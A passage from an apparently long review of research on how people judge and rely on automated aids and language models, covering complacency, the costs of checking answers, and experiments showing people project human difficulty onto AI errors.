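Complacency is compatible with this harsh reaction to easy mistakes because the two occur in different situations. Complacency experiments test whether people notice a failure, while the target-finding experiments test what people do after noticing one. The same person can show both, as the students in the spacecraft simulation did when their trust rose for an hour and a half and then collapsed after a single wrong diagnosis.

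A system that is weak only on rare queries will rarely trigger the second reaction, because its users see few errors they can recognize. The target-finding experiments varied difficulty but not how often each kind of trial came up, so they provide no direct evidence about frequency.

### Whether it is rational to check less

Checking takes time, and time spent checking a system that is nearly always right is mostly wasted. Some theorists therefore argue that people who check reliable automation less are adapting sensibly. Suppose that *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

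$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If a check takes 2 minutes and always works, and a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes, checking saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above 5%. Model A, the imaginary model from the earlier example, is wrong 3.9% of the time overall, so a user who knows only that average should never check. This user will occasionally act on a wrong answer through bad luck rather than carelessness.

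The conclusion changes if the user knows where the errors are. In 100 typical questions, model A makes an average of 1.9 errors on the 95 frequent ones and 2 on the 5 rare ones.

| What the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 156 | 156 |
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Only the rare questions | 10 | 76 | 86 |

As the theorists' argument implies, checking nothing is better than checking everything, but checking only the rare questions results in a little over half the loss of checking nothing. This strategy requires failures to cluster in situations that the user can recognize. A user who can't tell which questions are rare can only check everything or nothing. Researchers who ran the target-finding experiments recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can and can't do, which would make it possible to check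 only the rare questions.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the consequences of an error. If acting on a wrong answer wasted ten hours instead of 40 minutes, checking would save time on average whenever the chance of an error was above a third of one percent, and the user should check even the frequent questions. A rule of thumb learned on recipes could be disastrous for drug doses, even if the model were equally accurate on both.

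The argument also assumes that the user knows *p*, and a short run of successes is weak evidence about it. A system that is wrong 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting five answers in a row right, and one that is wrong 14% of the time has the same chance of getting 20 right. To rule out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence, a user would need 59 correct answers in a row. If one question in 20 is rare, the user would have to ask about 1,180 questions to see 59 rare ones, and check the answers to all 59. People who stop checking also can't find out whether stopping was a mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a loop in which less checking has no visible bad consequences and so encourages even less, although they found little sign of it in their own data within two hours.

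*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to determine whether the participants in the flight simulation were rational or complacent by working out how often operators in such a simulation should look at the automated task. It calculates that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so high reliability gave people no good reason to look less often. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may instead have been slow to learn how to divide their attention.

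High reliability can't explain the results in the Navy report either, where one group of operators used an automated routine that missed seven of every 16 faults. They had good reason to watch the gauges, yet they still missed many of the routine's failures. Complacency may be the wrong word for this, since the routine failed about every minute and a half. The operators also had two other tasks to do at the same time, and the researchers had told them to focus on those.

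### Showing the reasons for advice

If people check less because checking takes effort, an aid that shows how it reached its advice might help. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 193 people, mostly students. In each of 120 trials, an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Participants accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle, and judged whether the aid's information was accurate. The aid was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others.

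All participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half of them also saw how it had calculated the scores, including which hazards it had included and how much weight each one had. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm on the route, the storm was still on the map but its symbol was missing from the aid's chart, so these participants could find the mistake by comparing the two.

With this extra detail, people more often accepted a correct recommendation while also judging the aid's information correctly (94% of the time, compared with 88%), and they no longer tended to reject good advice from the less reliable aid. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0.

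Seeing the aid's full calculation didn't help people catch its rare bad advice. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they saw the full calculation and 67% when they saw only the scores. They accepted the remaining third or so even though they learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a highly reliable aid didn't look closely at the extra information, but the study didn't track where people looked, so some may have read it and misunderstood it.

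The experiment is weaker evidence that reliability itself makes people careless. People who saw the full calculation rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. Reliability made no significant difference among those who saw only the scores, or when the researchers combined the two groups. No group received recommendations without an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether some transparency is better than none.

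A chatbot's equivalent of the full calculation would be a list of sources or a written chain of reasoning. These may well help careful users work faster, but they can't be expected to stop others from trusting the chatbot too readily. A chatbot's sources and stated reasons can also be wrong, whereas the chart in this experiment accurately displayed the aid's calculation.

### From gauges to chatbots

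Some of these findings should apply to people who ask chatbots questions. Users often consult a chatbot in the middle of other work, which is when operators missed failures in the flight simulation. A user who has never noticed an error is like the students who had never seen the spacecraft aid fail, and is probably less likely to catch an error than a user who has noticed one before. Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, but such warnings have limited value. The participants in nearly all of these experiments knew that the automation was imperfect, and in the spacecraft simulation one in five of those who had seen no failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

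The difficulty of staying alert for half an hour carries over less well to chatbot users. An operator has to notice a silent failure at an unpredictable moment and react within ten seconds, whereas a chatbot user asks for each answer and can usually take as long as necessary to check it. But users know less than the operators, who had training and could see every relevant reading. Someone asking about an obscure composer often has no idea what the answer should look like. Users also seldom get the immediate feedback that participants had in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment. Experiments on people checking language-model answers are a better guide to how users cope.

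A chatbot's reliability also changes from one question to the next, and people may find such changes hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues had people sort shapes into near-circles and near-ellipses with suggestions from cartoon characters, each with its own reliability. The characters' reliability affected how well people did when the characters appeared in separate sessions, but it mattered less when they appeared in random order, even though people could still see which character was making each suggestion. A chatbot answers questions about France and about a minor railway station in the same voice, with no label to show that the answers differ in reliability.

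The faults in the flight simulation also came in a quasi-random order, spread evenly over the four gauges, so participants could not have learned to watch one gauge more than the others. This is a fair test of whether people keep checking, but the automation in these experiments succeeded and failed at the same kinds of task, so participants never had to decide whether success on one kind was evidence of reliability on another. Rare queries are a special problem because they require that decision. A chatbot user who has seen 50 good answers to common questions and then asks about medieval Bulgaria has to decide whether those answers are evidence that the chatbot will be right about Bulgaria.

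## What people infer from one answer by a language model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. They call this the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked about the first question again. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

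In their notation, *b*(*x* | *f*) is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, and *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) is that belief after the person has seen the model's answer to question *x′*. The difference between the two is what the person inferred from that answer.

### The questions people choose to delegate

These inferences matter because people use them to decide what to ask. An ordinary benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions:

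$$\text{benchmark score} = \sum_x p(x)\,t(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the weight of question *x* in the set, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the weight of question *x* among those that people choose to give to model *f*:

$$\text{score in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x)$$

Because *h* depends on the model, the mix of questions people ask also depends on the model. If people find out that a model is bad at calculus and stop asking it about calculus, its calculus errors stop counting, but those errors count for more if people wrongly conclude that it is good at calculus.

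Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic, one of which, the narrow model, can do nothing else. The broad model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user with 100 questions of each kind correctly sees that the narrow model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the broad model can do all three.

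| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 300 questions | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Questions the user delegates | 100 | 300 |
| Correct on delegated questions | 100 (100%) | 200 (67%) |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 0 | 100 |

The broad model correctly answers every question that the narrow model does, and 100 more, but it is less accurate on the questions it receives. Whether it is also less useful depends on how much time a wrong answer wastes. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ten, each model saves the user 1,000 minutes overall. If a wrong answer wastes more than ten minutes, the user is better off with the narrow model.

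Vafa and colleagues prove that a weaker model can do better than a stronger one on the questions people choose to give them. This is possible for any two models where the stronger one gets right everything the weaker one does, as long as the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, people give the stronger model only a question it will get wrong and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real people are unlikely to choose so badly, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

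The same reasoning applies to the imaginary models A and B. Model B is right on 99% of frequent queries and 40% of rare ones, so it is the better choice for a user who knows to ask only frequent queries. Its weakness on rare queries does harm only to the extent that people trust its answers to them.

### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. The researchers didn't name any particular model in the survey, so the judgments reflect what people expect of language models in general. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. Of these, 57 were MMLU tasks on subjects such as law and chemistry, and 22 were BIG-Bench Hard tasks designed to be difficult for language models, such as logic puzzles.

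In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most answers didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers looked for pairs that did. They ran the survey in seven stages. After each one, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. The final dataset has 18,972 judgments, of which 18,480 come from individuals and 492 are each the majority view of at least eight people. Selecting pairs this way is sensible for studying how beliefs change, but it means the dataset can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary answer changes an ordinary user's mind.

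People were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. For 10,000 random pairs, the trained BERT model predicted an average chance of revision of 0.46 if the first answer was wrong and 0.32 if it was right. Both numbers may be too high for random pairs, since the model was trained on data with unusually many revisions. But the participants' own responses showed the same pattern.

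After seeing Llama-2 70B, a large open model, answer one question correctly, participants sometimes became more confident about a second question that it got wrong. In one case, the model correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household spends but got a line of simple arithmetic wrong. In another, it correctly tracked Claire's position through a series of swaps in a soccer team but got Alice's position wrong in a nearly identical puzzle.

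People are apparently better at making such inferences about each other. In a small follow-up on high school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues collected 300 answers from 15 people, along with answers from language models. Separate participants judged pairs of these answers, knowing that each came from a person or an AI system but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. The judges couldn't have applied different standards to people and machines, so the difference must lie in the answers. A person who can do one chemistry problem can usually do a similar one, and this was less true of the models. In *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an MIT news article about the research, Rambachan says that language models lack the patterns of expertise that people have, and that users may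 get better at predicting the models with practice.

### Easy successes and easy failures

One example from the BERT model, directly relevant to rare queries, pairs a basic question about color with a complex one about chemistry. People are unlikely to change their minds about whether a language model can answer the chemistry question if it gets the color question right, but are more likely to if it gets the color question wrong. Vafa and colleagues warn that this interpretation doesn't hold for every pair, though MIT reports it as a general tendency among the participants.

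This counts against a simple account of inflated trust, in which each good answer to a common question makes people a little more confident about obscure ones. A user who doesn't generalize this way knows that 50 good recipes from a chatbot are almost no evidence of whether it knows about medieval Bulgaria.

The example doesn't rule out inflated trust, however. Common questions aren't always easy, and people may learn more from success on a hard one. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, and 50 answers might have an effect that one doesn't. Vafa and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, the effect of several answers could be calculated from the effect of each one, but they didn't test those assumptions. And if the user was already 80% confident that the chatbot knew about medieval Bulgaria, that confidence may be far too high even if the recipes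 didn't change it.

A failure on an easy question may also matter less than the color example suggests. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and real money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50.

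The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated opinion of AI's usefulness more than errors on hard ones did, so people may think less of a tool without relying on it less.

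The bids also changed surprisingly little with the number of errors. A bid of $0.27 makes sense for someone who expects to succeed about 54% of the time, and a bid of $0.21 for someone who expects 42%. The implied expectation fell by only 12 points when the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 40, from 90% to 50%. Participants may have been cautious partly because they doubted their own skills, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

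### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues draw a more striking conclusion from their data, that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly because people expect too much of them. To reach it, they compared eight language models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold about them. For each pair of questions, a model's score was

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

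where *y* is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if it didn't, *b* is the predicted belief that it would get it right, and *α* is the importance of wrong answers relative to right ones. The score is high when people expect success on questions the model gets right and failure on those it gets wrong. The researchers averaged it over pairs and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

Delegating is worthwhile only when the probability of a right answer exceeds *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when right and wrong answers matter equally, as in the ten-minute example, and 99% when a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. A penalty for wrong answers sets the confidence a model needs before it should guess in the same way.

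| Delegation threshold | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Alpaca, one of the four smallest models, goes from worst to best.

The table does show the reversal, but the difference is tiny. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly 1 minus the average belief about those questions. This means people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs, and the table gives no margins of error. GPT-4 also ranks last at 99% under a second scoring formula, but that formula uses the same predicted beliefs,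 so it adds little independent support.

Those beliefs are uncertain because the comparison of models uses BERT's predictions in place of survey participants' answers. BERT predicts only whether a belief will change, so the researchers filled in the new belief using averages from the survey. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly told them apart 81% of the time. This figure may overstate BERT's accuracy, because the researchers had picked the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of predictions by an earlier version of the same model.

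The method may also favor weaker models at high thresholds almost automatically. The predicted beliefs depend only on the questions and whether the model got the first one right, not on which model is answering. GPT-4 gets more first questions right, so the method predicts that people will expect more of it on second questions, including those it gets wrong. Someone who expected every model to fail at everything would get a nearly perfect score at the 99% threshold without knowing where any model's weaknesses are.

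Nobody in the survey delegated any questions to the models, so the table is also better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how the models perform in use. If people's average belief was around 60%, those who insisted on 99% confidence would have delegated hardly any questions to any of the models.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, but people may find their remaining errors just as hard to predict. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and found that even those that did well on conventional benchmarks often misunderstood concepts in ways that people don't.

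The survey didn't vary how often people ask a question, which is its main limitation as evidence about rare queries. The model comparison used questions drawn at random from the two benchmarks, which were weighted equally, and no participant saw a run of successes on common questions before judging a rare one.

### Expectations that people bring with them

If single answers seldom change people's beliefs, much of their trust in a model on rare queries must come from their prior beliefs, which seem generous. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many an AI system or another person had got right. Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they thought they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Other participants learned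 the true score after every set. After 16 sets, they still estimated an accurate AI's score about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person's.

What people are told about a model also affects how they judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT and Claude models. They first read a page that described the model accurately, or as better or worse than it was. Some people using GPT-3.5, for example, read that it was GPT-5. Before the first task, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people with an undersold one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks with the model, the gap was smaller but still there.

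How people's impressions of the model changed had no detectable relation to the quality of what they produced with it. The change was strongly related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations, with a correlation of about 0.5. But GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such noisy grades could hide a real effect of quality. The correlation with expectations is also unsurprising, because a person who reports that a model exceeded expectations will naturally report a better impression of it. The tasks, which included inventing funny acronyms, had few clear right answers, so the results may not apply to factual questions, where a user who checks can find a definite error.

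Interviews in Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues' *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) suggest that some expectations come from what people already believe about other chatbots and web search. The 20 participants, all students, relied on these beliefs when they used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for the first time. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, though participants didn't feel the need to check them.

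### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

People also carry beliefs about a system from one kind of task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant with prewritten answers. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, in one of six orders. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

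A participant whose belief that the assistant would be right was 10 points higher than someone else's at the end of one task began the next task with a belief about 3 points higher, or about 4 in an alternative analysis. Once the researchers accounted for the belief at the end of the previous task, the assistant's actual accuracy on that task had no further effect on the starting belief. Beliefs also affected reliance, since people who expected the assistant to be right were more likely to let it answer.

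Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because if a single ability accounts for most of the differences between language models, success at one task is some evidence of success at another. The participants could not have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately.

The effect is also modest. Suppose it applies equally to different subjects, and a run of good recipes raises a user's confidence in a chatbot's cooking from 70% to 90%. The user would then be about 6 points more confident in its answers about medieval Bulgaria. A user who judges model A by its average overrates it on rare queries by 36 points, and an effect of this size could explain only a small part of that gap.

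People were also slow to learn from what they saw. Before each task, participants estimated how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Biswas and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how far participants' beliefs should move after each trial, and found that they moved about half that far. This slow learning would do the most harm on rare queries, where a user gets few chances to learn.

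Kelly and colleagues come closest to showing inflated trust in a system's weak areas, because they measured expected and actual accuracy on the same questions. They asked trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, and a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected the AI's abilities across topics to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, although the true pattern was similar for both. After four rounds of feedback, their estimates for the less accurate AI systems were still too close to the overall average, which made them too low on the systems' best topics and too high on their worst.

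The experiment took place in January 2023 with language models that are very weak by today's standards, and each topic made up a quarter of the questions. If a topic the models handled badly had come up only once in 20 questions, people would have had even less evidence to correct their expectations.

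## Judging AI by what humans find easy or hard

People seem to judge AI the way they judge other people. A teacher who sees a pupil fail to add two numbers won't set long division, because people who can do long division can add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. If that assumption is wrong, users will misjudge which questions a model can answer, even when they know roughly how accurate it is overall.

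### Why easy failures and hard successes count for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux's model has two parts. The first is a theory of test-takers in general. Abler ones do better on every question, everyone does worse on harder questions, and the most informative results are successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones. The IRT formula has these properties. The second part is the projection itself. To judge how hard a question is for an AI, people mix its human difficulty with whatever they know about its difficulty for the AI:

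$$\text{perceived AI difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{true AI difficulty}$$

The degree of projection, *λ*, is 1 for someone who relies on human difficulty alone and 0 for someone who ignores it.

An invented example shows why this reasoning is sound for people. Suppose that half of the applicants for a job are strong at mathematics and half are weak. Strong applicants get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak applicants get 80% and 15% right. If an applicant fails an easy question, Bayes' rule gives the employer the chance that this applicant is strong:

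$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{easy failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.09$$

The same calculation for the other possible results gives the employer these expectations:

| What the employer has seen | Chance that the applicant is strong | Chance of getting another easy question right | Chance of getting another hard question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 89% | 38% |
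| Easy success | 55% | 90% | 40% |
| Hard success | 80% | 94% | 51% |
| Easy failure | 9% | 82% | 19% |
| Hard failure | 32% | 86% | 29% |

An easy success hardly changes anything, because weak applicants usually manage it too. A hard success or an easy failure changes a great deal.

Now suppose that the employer is choosing an AI system. Half of the systems on the market are good and get 80% of questions right, and the other half are poor and get 50% right. Both kinds do equally well on questions that humans find easy and questions that humans find hard. The chance that a system will get the next question right is therefore 65% at first, 68% after one success and 59% after one failure, regardless of how hard humans find either question. An employer who still uses the table for people will see a system fail an easy question, expect it to get only 19% of hard questions right instead of 59%,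 and may turn down a useful system. If the system gets a hard question right, the same employer will expect 94% on easy questions, which is 26 points too high. For these systems, all of the table's numbers are too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones.

Even for people, failing an easy question is strong evidence of weakness only if strong applicants fail such questions much less often than weak ones do. If strong applicants failed 2% of easy questions and weak applicants only 4%, an applicant who failed one would have a 33% chance of being strong, about the same as an applicant who failed a hard question.

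### Predictions about 414 mathematics problems

To test whether people reason this way about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. About 40 adults attempted each problem, and the researchers measured its difficulty for humans by the share who got it wrong. People got about 5% of answers wrong on the easiest tenth of the problems and 79% on the hardest tenth. ChatGPT 3.5, which the researchers tested in August 2023, got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. But it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including some that nearly everyone solved.

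Other participants then predicted these results and received small payments based on their accuracy. One group of 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and another group of 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Neither group knew about the other, and everyone tried each problem before predicting the result.

People's predictions of ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 3.2 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty, from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Its actual accuracy was around 80% at every level of difficulty, so people overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their average prediction was also 80%, which means they were about right on the total number of errors but misjudged how those errors were spread across easy and hard problems. A user who judges model A by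 its average makes the same kind of mistake.

Predictions for people fell about twice as fast as for ChatGPT, by 6.7 points for every 10 points of difficulty. Participants may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have projected it fully but thought of ChatGPT as an unusually good mathematician, whose results would suffer less on hard problems. The second explanation has some support. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for people fell by 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

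Participants also revised their beliefs as the model predicts. Each one judged a very hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and then judged the first one again. Success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence by an estimated 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on one of the easiest lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. People thus treat success on an easy problem as weak evidence, as they did when Vafa and colleagues paired a question about color with one about chemistry. The difference may be smaller for failures because people also generalize directly between similar problems. The problem they were judging was hard, so failure on another hard problem would count for more.

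ChatGPT's accuracy may have fallen slightly as problems got harder for humans. The best estimate is about 1 point for every 10 points of difficulty, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 414 problems. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to two other models. The accuracy of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, fell by about 3 points for every 10, almost exactly the slope that people expected of ChatGPT. GPT-4 got nearly all of the easy problems right, and its accuracy fell by only about 1 point for every 10. The same belief about difficulty would therefore have been roughly correct for Bard but much too pessimistic about GPT-4 on hard problems.

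### Sixty decisions with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people drop a mistaken belief once they have seen enough results. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI. After each problem, they learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. Half of the problems were at grade-school level, and people solved 78% of these. The other half were at high-school level, and people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so the best policy was to use it only for the high-school problems. At the end, for more money, participants chose a person or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

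The researchers introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They introduced it to the other 58 as a "black box" and described it without referring to humans.

| | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| Chose the AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
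| Expected AI accuracy at the start: easy, hard | 89%, 79% | 75%, 63% |
| Expected AI accuracy at the end: easy, hard | 71%, 70% | 61%, 65% |

Dreyfuss and Raux explain over-adoption by assuming that people judge humans and AI on a single scale of ability. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI and sees it beat people on hard problems will conclude that it is more capable than people, and so must beat them on easy problems too. Such a person will use the AI for everything or for nothing. In their theory, this delays adoption while a technology is improving and, once people adopt it, leads them to use it even where people do better. Most participants in both groups split the work between humans and the AI, so few can have been reasoning exactly this way after 60 problems.

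The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. At the start, participants expected Morgan to do 10 points better on easy problems than on hard ones, and they expected a similar gap, 12 points, for the black box. The new description therefore made people less optimistic about the AI in general without narrowing the gap they expected, and lower optimism by itself could discourage them from using the AI for everything. But when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these initial expectations, the difference in over-adoption remained at about 20 points. They also found that people who expected more of Morgan on easy problems tended to expect more of it on hard ones, and that this link was weaker for the black box, which suggests that people relied less on a single scale of ability when judging it.

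In an earlier, larger round with 309 participants, people also over-adopted the black box less, but the black-box group was no more likely to make the best choice. Many participants seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux stated the school levels in the second round. The improvement in decisions appeared only in that smaller round and was barely statistically significant.

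Over-adoption also reduced scores only slightly in this experiment. The best policy would have produced an average of 14.4 correct answers on the final 20 problems, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for all of them. By the end, the Morgan group believed that the AI and people were about equally good at easy problems (71% and 72%), so using Morgan for everything would have seemed nearly harmless to them.

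### Errors that no person would make

Projection may also affect how people react to a chatbot that misunderstands them. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. Its main failure is giving a good answer to a question the user didn't ask. When one user asked which car seat to buy, Dewey explained where to install a car seat. When another asked much the same question in different words, it discussed brands of baby food.

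Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs in real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be more likely to misunderstand the question in one way than in the other. The researchers then recruited 905 people who were parents or hoped to be. All of them saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Some participants saw the more reasonable mistakes, and others saw the less reasonable ones.

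After the chatbot Dewey's first useless answer, people who saw an unreasonable mistake estimated its accuracy about 14 points lower than people who saw a reasonable one. At the end, 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the choice of link is better evidence.

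Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people treat an inhuman mistake as a sign of general incompetence, and that they are wrong to do so because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. That conclusion is less secure than the mathematics results. No group in this experiment judged a human adviser, so the experiment can't show that people applied a human standard. Some participants may also not have noticed that the reasonable mistakes were mistakes. The parents who rated usefulness had instructions to watch for answers that only looked useful at a glance, and an answer about installing a car seat could well look useful at a glance to someone who wanted to buy one.

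In an interview in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggests that developers could give more weight in training to the mistakes that damage trust most. This would keep people from abandoning a good chatbot over a few strange answers. It could also make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is, if developers removed the absurd mistakes that make users cautious and left the plausible ones.

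### An experiment in which easy errors made little difference

The mathematics and parenting experiments measured reactions to one or two answers. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues gave people ten, and its results support human projection less. Partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results, the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids for the tool more than failures on complex ones. But the average bids, $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.161). If difficulty made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 16% of the time.

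The location of the errors could still have a modest effect. The estimated gap before rounding was closer to one cent than two, and its margin of error extends to about three cents. Going from one error to five lowered bids by six cents, so location could matter up to half as much. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap of five cents but not a much smaller one.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment, which is how well a tool's pattern of errors matches what the user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is about what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people readily rely on it because they know what it does. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, with all the errors at one end, so the pattern was easy to spot. People may not mind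 an inhuman pattern of errors if they can see it.

This explanation came after the results, and Anthis and colleagues propose testing it with patterns that are harder to spot. They also report that, in an unplanned comparison, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did penalize easy errors more, at least when there were five such errors. These people may know less about what to expect from AI and rely more on what they know about humans.

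A simpler explanation follows from Dreyfuss and Raux's own model. All participants saw the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed on easy ones had also succeeded on all the hard ones. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the tool would find those failures unusually damning, but also those successes unusually impressive. If the employer in the earlier example sees an applicant fail an easy question and answer a hard one correctly, the chance that the applicant is strong is 29%, compared with 37% if the results are reversed. That gap is only 8 points, whereas it was 23 when the employer saw a single failure. In the simplest version of IRT the gap disappears, because that version counts only how many questions a test-taker got right. A participant who projected human difficulty perfectly might therefore have bid the same in both groups.

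The two studies also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked about the AI's chance of solving one particular hard problem, while Anthis and colleagues averaged bids over eight new diagrams of mixed complexity. If people who had seen easy errors bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, the average would not show either change. A complex diagram takes longer to draw than a simple one, but people don't necessarily fail at it more often, so "easy" and "hard" may have meant less for diagrams than for mathematics.

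The results are consistent with each other if people react strongly to an AI's failure on an easy task when they have seen little else, and less strongly when they also know it has succeeded on hard tasks. Operators in the target-finding experiments trusted an aid less after it failed on easy trials, but their loss of trust did not match what those trials showed about its overall ability.

### Whether human difficulty is still a poor guide

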